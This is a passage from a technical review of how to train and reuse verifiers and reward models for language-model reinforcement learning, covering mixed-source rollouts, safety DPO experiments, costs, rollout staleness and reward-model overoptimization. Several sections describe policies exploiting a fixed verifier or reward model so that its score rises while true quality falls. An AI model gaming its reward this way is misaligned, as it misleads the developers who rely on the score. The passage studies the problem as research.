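| Features, predicting the surviving fraction | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

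The critic trained on outcomes alone helped with Sonnet's attempts but did worse than chance on Opus's. The researchers conclude that it overfitted to one model and that behavioural features prevent this. The 15-point difference between the two models is probably real, but the evidence that the features prevent overfitting is weaker. Each figure comes from at most 148 tasks, so the sampling error is around four points, and the 2.6-point gain on Opus is four tasks at most. One of the other critics trained with features also did worse than chance on Opus. The experiment also didn't vary how many models supplied the training rollouts, so it can't show that adding models would have helped.

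The last column is odd because the best critic gained 15.9 points on the two models combined, but only 3.9 and 2.6 on them separately. The larger number of candidates doesn't explain this, because the same critic gained 14.8 points when it chose among four attempts from the combined set. The critic that predicted the surviving fraction was slightly better than chance on each model and far worse than chance on the two combined. Both patterns would appear if each critic tended to favour one model's attempts, which helps when that model is the stronger one and hurts when it is the weaker. Combining the models also brings in tasks that one always solved and the other never did, where recognising which model made an attempt is enough to pick a correct one. Some of the 15.9 points may therefore come from recognising Claude Opus or Claude Sonnet, which wouldn't help a developer who runs only one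 of them. Counting how often each critic chose each model's attempts would show whether the critics favoured one model.

### Mistakes from unfamiliar sources

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a 30-billion-parameter coding model to write a test along with each patch, so that the test could act as the verifier. Reinforcement learning rewarded tests that caught wrong patches. Some of these were the policy's own failed attempts at the same task. Others were altered versions of its current patch, made by mechanical edits (such as changing a boundary value) or by a separate, stronger model. The researchers then measured what share of wrong patches from four sources the tests rejected:

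| Source of the wrong patches | Untrained model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of edit used in training | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Other kinds of edit | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| Rewrites by a model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Natural failures of independent systems | 51% | 62% | 74% |

Natural failures are harder to catch than familiar edits even for the untrained model, whose rejection rate falls from 72% to 51%. The trained model's rate falls less, from 91% to 74%, so its drop need not mean that it learned errors specific to its training source. Training raised the rejection rate by 19 points on familiar edits and by 23 on natural failures, so what the model learned seems to have carried over completely. Its tests still accepted 78% of correct alternative patches in the hardest setting.

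Unlike most verifiers, this one relies on tests, which respond to what a program does and not to its author's style. A verifier that reads the patch or the agent's reasoning can base its scores partly on style, so it may carry over less well to other models.

The source of the wrong patches did matter. The researchers froze the finished tests and ran them on newly generated wrong variants. The tests caught 66% of these after training on mechanical edits alone, 71% when a weak model also wrote variants, 78% with a sibling of the policy and 85% with the stronger model. Every added model helped, but the benefit seems to depend more on the model's ability than on its distance from the policy, since the sibling helped more than the weak model. A developer might get a similar benefit from harder mistakes by the same policy.

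### A direct comparison for verifiers

Shum and colleagues made the most direct comparison of single and mixed sources while developing SWE-RM, a coding verifier. They trained verifiers to judge two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, using rollouts from the agent being judged (on-policy), from Claude Sonnet 4 (off-policy), or from a mix of the two.

| Training rollouts | AUC (Flash / Max) | Calibration error (Flash / Max) | Best-of-32 accuracy (Flash / Max) |
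|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 0.785 / 0.727 | 0.148 / 0.067 | 58.6% / 71.0% |
| Off-policy | 0.778 / 0.728 | 0.113 / 0.145 | 58.2% / 70.6% |
| Mixed | 0.804 / 0.751 | 0.033 / 0.082 | 59.6% / 70.2% |

Mixing rollouts raised AUC by about 0.02 for both agents. Compared with on-policy data, it cut Flash's calibration error by more than three quarters but made Max's slightly worse. Best-of-32 accuracy rose by 1.0 point for Flash and fell by 0.8 for Max, but these differences amount to only four or five tasks out of 500 and could easily be due to chance.

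Shum and colleagues recommend the mixture as the best balance, and the AUCs give that some support, despite the drawbacks of pooling all the tasks. The other two rows are more surprising, because a verifier trained only on Claude's attempts ranked the Qwen agents' attempts almost as well as one trained on those agents' own. So, at least for these models and tasks, a verifier doesn't seem to depend heavily on training on the particular mistakes of the policy it ranks.

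The same researchers also varied where the tasks came from, and one source did at least as well as several on AUC and best-of-32 accuracy. Training on tasks from SWE-rebench alone gave AUCs of 0.814 for Flash and 0.774 for Max. Adding tasks from SWE-smith and SWE-Gym lowered these to 0.807 and 0.766, left best-of-32 accuracy unchanged at 61.2% and 71.8%, and improved calibration a little. If one collection has better tests or clearer descriptions than the others, adding the others lowers the average quality of the training data.

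SWE-RM itself, trained on the mixture, also worked on attempts by OpenHands-LM-32B, a model that supplied none of its training data. It reached a best-of-32 accuracy of 48.8%, compared with 44.6% for the best of four other verifiers. Those verifiers differ from SWE-RM in size, training data and maximum input length, so the mixture of policies may not explain its higher accuracy.

### Errors that related models share

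A verifier starts out as an ordinary language model, and the choice of that model matters too. It may approve a wrong solution because it would have made the same mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine kinds of problem, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and science questions. They didn't train any verifiers. They asked each model to reason about a solution and declare it correct or incorrect, then calculated

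$$\text{verifier gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct})$$

Suppose a policy is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 25 points over the policy's own accuracy. If the verifier accepts 60% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain drops to 10 points.

Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a verifier from a different family, such as a Llama model checking a Qwen model's solutions. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Reasoning training strengthened this pattern, making Qwen models better at judging other families' solutions but more likely to approve their own mistakes.

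Besides resemblance, another cause may be that some models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already checked its work has corrected the mistakes it can recognise, so it finds few more on a second check.

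These results apply most directly to a model judge that marks rollouts. A judge from the policy's own family will probably accept more of the policy's wrong answers, and those errors then become training data, so a judge from another family is safer. The results apply less clearly to a trained verifier, because training provides marks on the mistakes that the starting model would approve. Training made Sareen and colleagues' model a much better judge of its own solutions. Nobody seems to have trained verifiers from several families on the same rollouts to see how much the choice of family still matters after training.

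There is some reason to train a reward model on rollouts from the policy it will score. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that models with higher scores tended to be better at best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning with PPO, a high score was necessary but not sufficient, because the outcome also depended on the training set-up. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to train their own reward model in their own workflow, using the recipe of a high-scoring one, instead of using the finished model. Rollouts from the developer's own deployment are the natural data for this training.

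### How the author can give away the label

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of two parts, the quality $q$ of the output and a bonus $s$ for its author. If author $a$ wrote the accepted output and author $b$ the rejected one, the margin is

$$\big[q(x,y^+) - q(x,y^-)\big] + \big[s(a) - s(b)\big]$$

When the same model wrote both outputs, the second bracket is zero and only quality can lower the loss. If model $a$ wrote every accepted output and model $b$ wrote every rejected one, the reward model can push the loss towards zero by raising $s(a)$, without learning anything about quality.

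Even in a less extreme mixture, which model wrote an output is a strong clue to whether it was accepted. Suppose model A solves a prompt 70% of the time and model B 30%. In pairs with an accepted output from one model and a rejected output from the other, A wrote the accepted output 84% of the time. A reward model that uses only this information can reduce the loss on these pairs from 0.69 to 0.43. Its scores correctly reflect that A's outputs are better on average, but they can't help choose among several outputs by A.

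A verifier trained on single outputs instead of pairs can also learn the shortcut of recognising which model wrote an output. If A and B supply equal numbers of rollouts, a verifier that does only this has an AUC of 0.70 on the combined data and 0.5 on either model's outputs alone.

In DPO, the effect is on the policy itself, which learns to write more like the source of the accepted outputs and less like the source of the rejected ones. This may explain why the policy that He and colleagues trained got worse when its own outputs were always the rejected ones.

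### Safety training with one model's outputs

The strongest evidence for a single source concerns refusals of harmful requests. Yifan Wang, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. The prompts stayed the same while the source of the paired outputs changed:

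- For pairs from the model's own outputs, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses.
- For pairs from a pool, the reward model picked the best and worst of 11 responses by 11 models, including GPT-4o and the model in training.
- Human-labelled pairs were the dataset's original comparisons, in which other models wrote both responses.
- In direct pairs, GPT-4o's response was always the accepted one and the model's own response was always the rejected one.

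The researchers then gave each model 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called AdvBench, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share that received a 5, the most harmful rating:

| Model | Own outputs | Pool of 11 | Human-labelled | GPT-4o accepted, own rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
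| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 30% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 66% |

Training on the model's own outputs produced the safest model in all six cases, while direct pairs with GPT-4o led to by far the most harmful replies of these four options. Replacing GPT-4o with a larger model from the trained model's own family gave similar results (50% for Llama-3.1-8B). A second set of safety prompts led to the same conclusion.

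The researchers explain the pattern by how easily a linear classifier can tell accepted outputs from rejected ones. On the GPT-4o pairs, the classifier they trained scored nearly every accepted output close to 1 and nearly every rejected output close to 0. On pairs from a model's own outputs, the scores overlapped. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few steps, which suggests that the policy learned an easy way to separate the two sides but not much about safety.

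Accepted and rejected outputs can also be easy to separate for a good reason. If every accepted output refused a harmful request and every rejected one complied, a classifier could separate them easily, and the difference would be the one the policy should learn. The researchers found that the safest models came from data that was moderately easy to separate, and suggest that the hardest data to separate had weak or inconsistent labels. A more specific check is to train the classifier on the mixed pairs and test it on pairs in which one model wrote both outputs. If its accuracy falls to about 50%, it was recognising which model wrote each output.

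### How far can the safety result be trusted?

With 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B's 14-point gap between its own outputs and the pool has a margin of error of about 12 points. The gaps of two or three points for other models could each be chance, although all six are in the same direction. The 40-point gap between own outputs and the GPT-4o pairs is much too large to be chance.

The comparison with the pool also depends on the judge. Yifan Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure that counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, own outputs and the pool tie at a 43% attack success rate for Llama-3.1-8B, and the pool is safer for the other five models. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the rate is 68% with own outputs and 12% with the pool. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more accurate, because a search for stock phrases can easily miss refusals that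 are worded differently. In an example from the paper, the model trained on the pool opens with "Sorry, but I can't", while the model trained on its own outputs refuses by calling the request inappropriate for the platform. Still, only GPT-4o's ratings show an advantage for own outputs over a pool. The evidence that direct pairs do harm is stronger, since the cruder measure also favours own outputs over the GPT-4o pairs for five of the six models.

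It is less clear why direct pairs do harm, but one comparison comes close to isolating the cause. The researchers kept the accepted responses from the human-labelled pairs and replaced the rejected ones with the model's own. The share of harmful replies rose from 27% to 64% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 26% to 57% on average over the six models. The accepted responses were the same in both datasets, so their quality can't explain the change.

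Two explanations remain: the label could be predicted from which model wrote the response, or many of the labels were wrong. Nobody checked whether the accepted response in a direct pair was safer than the model's own. The models had already had safety fine-tuning, so some of their own responses were presumably refusals, and training on a pair in which the rejected response is a refusal teaches the policy to comply. The study's design includes a version in which the reward model picks the better of GPT-4o's response and the model's own. Results for that version would separate the two explanations, but the table of safety results has none. The table also has no figures for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the direct pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

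The researchers tried to rule out three simpler clues in the pairs that combine human-chosen responses with the model's own. Before any changes, 51% of replies were harmful. Matching the average length of the two sides gave 49%, removing stray formatting marks gave 60%, and pairing only responses that were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. With 100 requests, a change would have to exceed about 14 points to stand out from chance, so these tests rule out only large effects. The researchers also removed only one clue at a time, so the tests could miss the effect of a model combining many small clues.

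Outside safety, the source of the training data barely changed average scores on five general benchmarks for any of the six models, so the paper's results give little support to its claim that data from several models improves general performance. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, is an exception. All six models scored 4 to 11 points higher after training on the GPT-4o pairs than after training on their own outputs. One possible reason is that a policy can't learn facts from its own outputs if none of them contain those facts.

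### When mixed pairs work

Other researchers deliberately mix responses from different models and get good results. He et al. collected eight responses to each prompt, four from the policy and four from a pool of outside models, had a judge score them all, and recommend mixing the two kinds. As the section on pairing described, this worked best when either the policy's response or the outside model's could win a pair. But all three datasets in that comparison contained outside responses, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing beats a single source.

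He and colleagues also found that prompts make better training data when different models' responses to them receive similar scores. Training on prompts with a score variance of 1.5 or less gave better results than training on the others on every benchmark, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. They think that such prompts teach finer distinctions. Another possible reason is that a response's label is harder to guess from which model wrote it when all the models answer about equally well.

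*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) labels responses solely by which model wrote them. The researchers used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on accepted responses from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a still weaker one. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the accepted responses, the trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used much stronger models for the accepted responses. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote them instead, training raised accuracy on the GSM8K word problems by 5.5 points, although Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is worse at GSM8K than Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

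This seems to contradict the safety results, but in the weak-model recipe neither response came from the policy, so training never pushed the policy away from its own writing. Two small models also probably write more alike than GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter model do, so their responses differ mainly in quality. The human-labelled safety pairs also came entirely from other models, and they did far less harm than direct pairs. The most dangerous arrangement therefore seems to be always using the policy's own outputs as the rejected responses. However, the evidence for this comes from separate experiments with different models and tests. The recipe's results above also concern general ability, which barely changed in the safety study either.

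Outside outputs are also useful to a policy that rarely writes a good answer. UltraFeedback takes four responses to each prompt from a group of 17 models, so some responses are likely to be better than anything a weak policy can write. This may be why Zephyr-7B improved most in Sun and colleagues' experiments when it trained on UltraFeedback before its own responses. Training in stages lets the policy learn from both sources without pairing its own responses with an outside model's.

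### Combining several models without mixing pairs

A developer who wants the variety of several models can assign them to different prompts. Take the two models from before, with pass rates of 70% and 30%, and a budget of eight outputs per prompt. The table shows the expected number of accepted-rejected pairs per prompt:

| Arrangement | Both outputs by one model | Outputs by two models |
|---|---|---|
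| Four outputs from each model on every prompt | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Eight outputs from one model, chosen at random for each prompt | 11.8 | 0 |

With the same number of rollouts, the second arrangement gives more than twice as many single-author pairs. The random assignment matters because a verifier can confuse the author with the prompt's difficulty if the stronger model answers only the hard prompts.

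However, as the section on pairing explained, single-author pairs can't show whether a habit found in all of one model's outputs is helpful. Pairs that mix the models can, so a developer may want to include some, balanced so that each model wins equally often. In the first arrangement, B wins only about 1.4 of the 9.3 mixed pairs per prompt. Keeping those and an equal number that A wins leaves about 2.9 pairs in which the author doesn't predict the label. Wins have to be balanced between every two models, because a model that wins half of its pairs overall may still win nearly all of those against one weak model.

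Separating the prompts isn't enough for a verifier, because it learns from single outputs and A's are still accepted more often. The developer can correct this by weighting the outputs. If each of A's accepted outputs counts 0.71 times and each rejected one 1.67 times, with the weights reversed for B, both models have an effective pass rate of 50% and recognising which model wrote an output no longer lowers the loss. Dropping outputs until both models have a 50% pass rate has the same effect, but it discards 40% of the data. Either method makes the verifier's scores inaccurate as probabilities, so it needs recalibrating on the policy it will judge.

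The right test depends on where the developer will use the verifier. If it will judge only one policy, the test outputs should all come from that policy, because a high AUC on a mixture of models is weak evidence that the verifier works on that one. If the developer expects to replace the policy, it makes sense to exclude one model's rollouts from training and measure AUC within that model's mixed groups. A verifier that does well on the training models but falls to about 0.5 on the excluded one has learned patterns specific to the training models.

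## What does reuse cost, and when do stored rollouts go out of date?

Reusing a batch of rollouts saves the cost of generating a new one. The developer still pays to store the batch and train on it, and may pay for new grading, so the saving depends on generation's share of the total cost. Stored rollouts also become less useful as the policy changes, because they become less like its current outputs.

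### A budget for 80,000 rollouts

Generation can take a smaller share of the computing hours in reinforcement learning than the figure of over 80% that Miao and colleagues give. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) timed ordinary GRPO on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and generation took 37% to 67% of the total time. Training on an output therefore took about 0.5 to 1.7 times as long as generating it. Their models had a context limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and longer outputs would probably raise generation's share.

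The budget below assumes round prices, which a developer can replace with real ones. Writing a million tokens costs $1, and so does training on them. Reading a million tokens costs $0.30, or $0.05 if the server has already processed them. A sandbox, the isolated computer an agent works in, costs $0.10 an hour, and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

A short answer has 500 tokens. In a long agent run of 50 steps, the model writes 15,000 tokens and receives 45,000 tokens of tool results over half an hour. At each step it processes everything so far again, about 30,000 tokens on average, for a total of 1.5 million tokens per run.

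| Cost for 80,000 rollouts | Short answers | Long agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | $40 | $12,300 |
| Answer key, or five minutes of tests | under $1 | $670 |
| One 500-token verdict per rollout from a model judge | $52 | $1,480 |
| One verdict per rollout from a person | $80,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Storage of text and token probabilities for a year | under $1 | $6 |
| One pass of verifier training | $40 | $4,800 |

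The human figures assume two minutes at $30 an hour for a short answer and 20 minutes at $60 an hour for an agent run. Generating the agent runs costs $12,300, including $6,000 for re-reading, $4,000 for sandboxes and only $1,200 for the model's writing.

Based on Tian and colleagues' timings, $40 seems about right for a small model. With ordinary GRPO, their 8-billion-parameter model took 21.3 hours on four H200 chips to generate 131,072 groups of rollouts. If each group had eight rollouts, generating 80,000 would take 6.5 chip-hours, or $26 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour.

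Reuse saves the most on long agent runs with automatic tests. Training another verifier on the stored runs costs $4,800, compared with about $17,800 if the developer generates and tests a new batch first, so reuse cuts the cost by 73%. For short answers with an answer key, reuse halves the cost from $80 to $40.

When people mark the outputs, labelling accounts for most of the cost. Generating the short answers costs only $40 of a total of about $80,000, so keeping the answers but losing their marks would save very little, and the developer needs to protect the marks. Even 1,000 human verdicts on short answers cost $1,000, 25 times as much as generating the whole batch. Step labels from continuations can also cost more than the original outputs. They would add $640 for short answers if they take 16 times as much generation as the original outputs, as estimated in the section on verifiers.

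### Scoring stored rollouts again

A developer who finds a fault in the checker can correct the stored rewards without running the policy again. NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* describes a tool that sends stored outputs to a changed checker and records the new rewards. If the checker is a model judge, the judge has to run again. In the budget above, retesting all the stored agent runs costs $670, about a twentieth of the cost of generating and testing new ones.

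Rescoring is also a good way to compare two checkers, because both score the same outputs, so any difference comes from the checkers. If a judge failed on some rollouts because of a network error, the tool can rescore only those. The judge's settings must then stay the same, or the batch will contain scores made to two standards.

Changing one output's mark affects more than one training example. Suppose a group has three accepted and five rejected outputs, and the new checker accepts one of the five. The three pairs that ranked it below an accepted output disappear, and four new pairs rank it above the remaining rejected ones. The developer has to rebuild the pairs and retrain any model that used them. If all eight outputs had been rejected before, the correction would create the group's first seven pairs. Developers therefore have a reason to keep groups whose outputs all received the same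 mark, even when the current training method can't use them.

Some checkers can't safely rescore old outputs. NVIDIA's tool sorts checkers into three types: those that depend only on the stored record and the checker's settings, those that need information from the original session, and those that nobody has classified. It blocks the last two types unless the developer overrides it, because a checker that has lost its session data can return wrong rewards with no error message. For example, a test that inspects a database the agent modified needs that database as well as the transcript.

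### What to store

NVIDIA's tool needs one file with the outputs and another with the checker's inputs, such as the expected answer, because many checkers don't copy those inputs into their results. Systems that use old rollouts to update a policy need other information. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each record contains the prompt, every model turn, everything the environment returned, the reward, the collection step and the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

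| Item | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including system instructions and tool descriptions | A verifier must see the task that the policy saw |
| Complete output, with tool calls and results | Web pages and databases change, so a later call may return something else |
| Final files or other end state of an agent run | Tests can't run on a transcript alone |
| Temperature, length limit and other settings | Pass rates depend on them |
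| Model version and training step | The developer can measure the rollout's age |
| Probability of each sampled token | Policy updates on old outputs need it |
| Reference answer or tests, with the checker's version | A new checker needs the first, and the second shows which marks are out of date |
| Original mark and the judge's explanation | The developer can see what changed after rescoring |

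Training a verifier doesn't require the token probabilities, but they are worth saving because the software that generates text already computes them. Recomputing them later would require the old model's weights, and Tian and colleagues note that generation and training software give slightly different probabilities for the same model.

### How a verifier goes out of date

In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) tested a verifier on both the policy whose outputs it was trained on and the policy produced by reinforcement learning against that verifier. In their small artificial task, the model was given five numbers. A hidden rule turned each into another number, and the model had to write the five results in a row somewhere in its output. The policy and the verifier were both versions of GPT2-xl, an early language model.

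The verifier was accurate on the original policy's outputs but inaccurate on the trained policy's. Reducing the variety of the original outputs made the verifier more accurate on them, but it was still inaccurate on outputs outside that narrow range. High accuracy on held-out rollouts from the same batch can therefore be misleading, since it may only mean that the batch is uniform. Policies trained on the true reward did better than those trained on the verifier's score at every output length tested.

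Two effects are mixed here: the policy's outputs changed, and training favoured outputs that the verifier overrated. The second effect may be larger. Shum and colleagues' coding verifier ranked the Qwen agents' attempts almost as well after training only on Claude's, so unfamiliar outputs alone need not ruin a verifier. A verifier used only for best-of-N, while the policy trains on a different signal, will probably stay useful longer than one that supplies the reward.

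Some evidence suggests that a policy's outputs change slowly. *SPEC-RL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the words in a model's outputs with those it wrote for the same prompts one epoch earlier. The overlap was about 0.5 by the second epoch and later settled at about 0.7. But two solutions to the same problem share many words anyway, and the measure ignores word order. An epoch was also only six batches of prompts, and the learning rate was low.

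Their method for reusing old text provides stronger evidence. It goes through a stored output token by token and keeps each token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \ell\,\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the current one gives it 0.3, the method keeps the token 75% of the time when $\ell = 1$. At the first rejected token, it discards that token and everything after it, and the current policy continues from there. Even with $\ell = 1$, this slightly favours the old policy's choices, because the current policy can pick the rejected token again. In the example it does so 30% of the time, so if no other token has become less likely, the token's overall probability is 0.33 instead of 0.3. Liu and colleagues allowed a larger $\ell$, which keeps more old text but moves the outputs further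 from what the current policy would write. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, they generated 66% fewer tokens on average, with little change in average accuracy.

### Optimising too hard against a fixed reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of this problem. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to label comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against each small model while tracking the policy's score from the large one. The large model's score rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising.

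They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to write them. With $d$ as its square root, the true score under best-of-N selection followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits DPO and related methods, although they have no separate reward model to exploit.

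More comparisons delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't change the true score, while training once on four times as many improved it substantially.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted divergence $K$:

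$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

If $K$ is much smaller than $\log M$, the policy misses some of the possible gain. If $K$ is much larger, the extra optimisation adds no gain and risks exploiting the reward model. They tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and the formula fitted well. For their smallest reward model, though, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well.

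The formula implies that extra comparisons add little to the gain. Increasing their number from 10,000 to 72,000, the number of pairs in the example batch, would raise the gain by only about 10%. The real increase may be even smaller, because Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, while many of the 72,000 pairs share a prompt.

It doesn't give a usable stopping point for reinforcement learning. The natural logarithm of 72,000 is about 11, but a policy can reach a much higher divergence before its true score falls. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), the severe decline came at a divergence of about 200, even though the reward model was trained on preferences for only 1,000 instructions. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

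### How often developers have collected new rollouts

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) updated their reward models and policies about once a week. Their reward model was unreliable at high scores because its training data contained few very good outputs. They had people compare outputs from the best current policies, added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new models on the mixture. Reinforcement learning makes outputs less varied, so they collected outputs from several versions of the policy at once.

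They also checked that the benefit didn't come only from having more data. They trained one policy with a reward model built from about 44,000 early comparisons. For the other, the reward model used the same number of comparisons, split equally among early outputs, outputs chosen by best-of-N and outputs from updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

Meta also collected comparisons in weekly batches for *Llama 2* (2023), and gathered new ones from the latest model before each round of tuning. It trained the reward model for one pass over the data, because longer training led to overfitting. But the third version of the policy became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems, because it was trained only on samples from the second. Meta said that bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions fixed this, though it published no figures for the improvement.

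Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training with a 410-million-parameter policy. Training the reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. The combined set was also larger, so its advantage may come more from its size than from mixing old and new data. Gains flattened after three rounds. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the safest choice, because a policy that had exploited one reward model often failed to recover when it continued training with a better one.

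For verifiers and reward models, the evidence favours adding new rollouts to the old ones. Discarding the old ones saves training time but removes examples of mistakes that may recur.

### Old data and repeated passes in policy training

Updating the policy on old rollouts is riskier, but recent work has found that it can tolerate much older ones than most systems use. Tian and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 4,096 updates and varied how often it generated a new batch:

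| Method | Batches generated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1,024 | 47.3% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 4 | 41.8% |
| Modified GRPO | 8 | 47.3% |
| Modified GRPO | 4 | 48.0% |
| Modified GRPO | 2 | 46.1% |
| Modified GRPO | 1 | 45.7% |

The modified version clips updates much less and ignores a rejected output once any of its tokens has become about 10,000 times less likely than when the old policy wrote it. The current policy would almost never write the opening that leads up to and includes such a token, and training on the text after it caused the collapse. With four batches, the modified method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by about a third. On the fifth model, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.2%. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they reported, so differences of a point or two mean little.

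Each rollout in that comparison contributed to only one update, so it tests old data and not repeated passes. Results on repetition depend heavily on the algorithm:

- *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested a method that doesn't limit how far the policy moves. On a task of copying a sequence in reverse, four passes over each batch left an error of 48.3%, against 2.0% with one pass. PPO and GRPO, which do have such limits, were much more stable.
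- *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training on the two most recent batches instead of one clearly helped, and that using four gave most of the available gain. Extra updates on the newest batch alone didn't explain the improvement.
- *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) kept the total amount of training data fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems. Moderate repetition worked about as well as using new problems.
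- *Prompt replay* (2026) reused prompts of medium difficulty but generated new outputs for them. The policy improved faster at first, though heavy reuse could make it level off earlier.

Systems that store rollouts for later policy updates usually limit how old those rollouts can be. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) deleted old rollouts, kept all the fresh ones in every batch and added stored ones whose rewards were far from their group's average. This beat both ordinary GRPO and unrestricted reuse at three model sizes. *DyJR* (2026) keeps only recent correct outputs, and *ReFlow* (2026) caps the share of stored rollouts in each batch.

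### Signs that new rollouts are needed

A fixed schedule is simple, but a developer can also measure whether a stored batch still fits the policy. Several checks need only a small sample of new outputs. At the prices above, generating 1,000 outputs would cost about 50 cents for short answers or $150 for agent runs.

- **The stored text has become unlikely.** The developer can run the current policy over stored outputs and apply the token test above with $\ell = 1$. If it keeps 99.9% of tokens on average, about 61% of 500-token answers survive whole. At 99%, fewer than 1% do. Long agent runs fail this test much sooner, although they may still contain useful examples for a verifier.
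- **Rejected outputs are losing probability fast.** In Tian and colleagues' unstable runs, the average ratio of current to original probability on rejected outputs dropped sharply before accuracy collapsed. In stable runs it stayed close to 1.
- **New outputs score above the stored range.** By definition, 1% of stored outputs score above the 99th percentile. If 20% of new outputs do, the reward model is judging many outputs of a kind it has rarely seen.
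- **The verifier's score and a separate check disagree.** As with verifiers trained during a run, a score that rises only on the verifier suggests that the policy is exploiting it.
- **Pass rates have moved.** If prompts that the policy used to solve half the time now pass 95% of the time, many stored failures show mistakes it no longer makes. New rollouts on the same prompts would yield few pairs, so the developer also needs harder prompts.

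A fall in the verifier's accuracy on new outputs is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons between early outputs, 70% between outputs chosen by best-of-N and 67% between outputs from updated policies. It had trained on all three kinds, so missing data can't fully explain the decline. Better outputs are probably harder to tell apart.

A small experiment can separate the two causes. The developer replaces a tenth of the stored training set with new rollouts, trains a second verifier on the updated set, and compares both verifiers on new prompts. For the example batch, the 8,000 new rollouts would cost about $4 for short answers or $1,230 for agent runs, plus marking and training. If the second verifier is clearly better on the current policy's outputs, the old batch needs refreshing. If the two perform equally well, a larger new batch is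 unlikely to help much.
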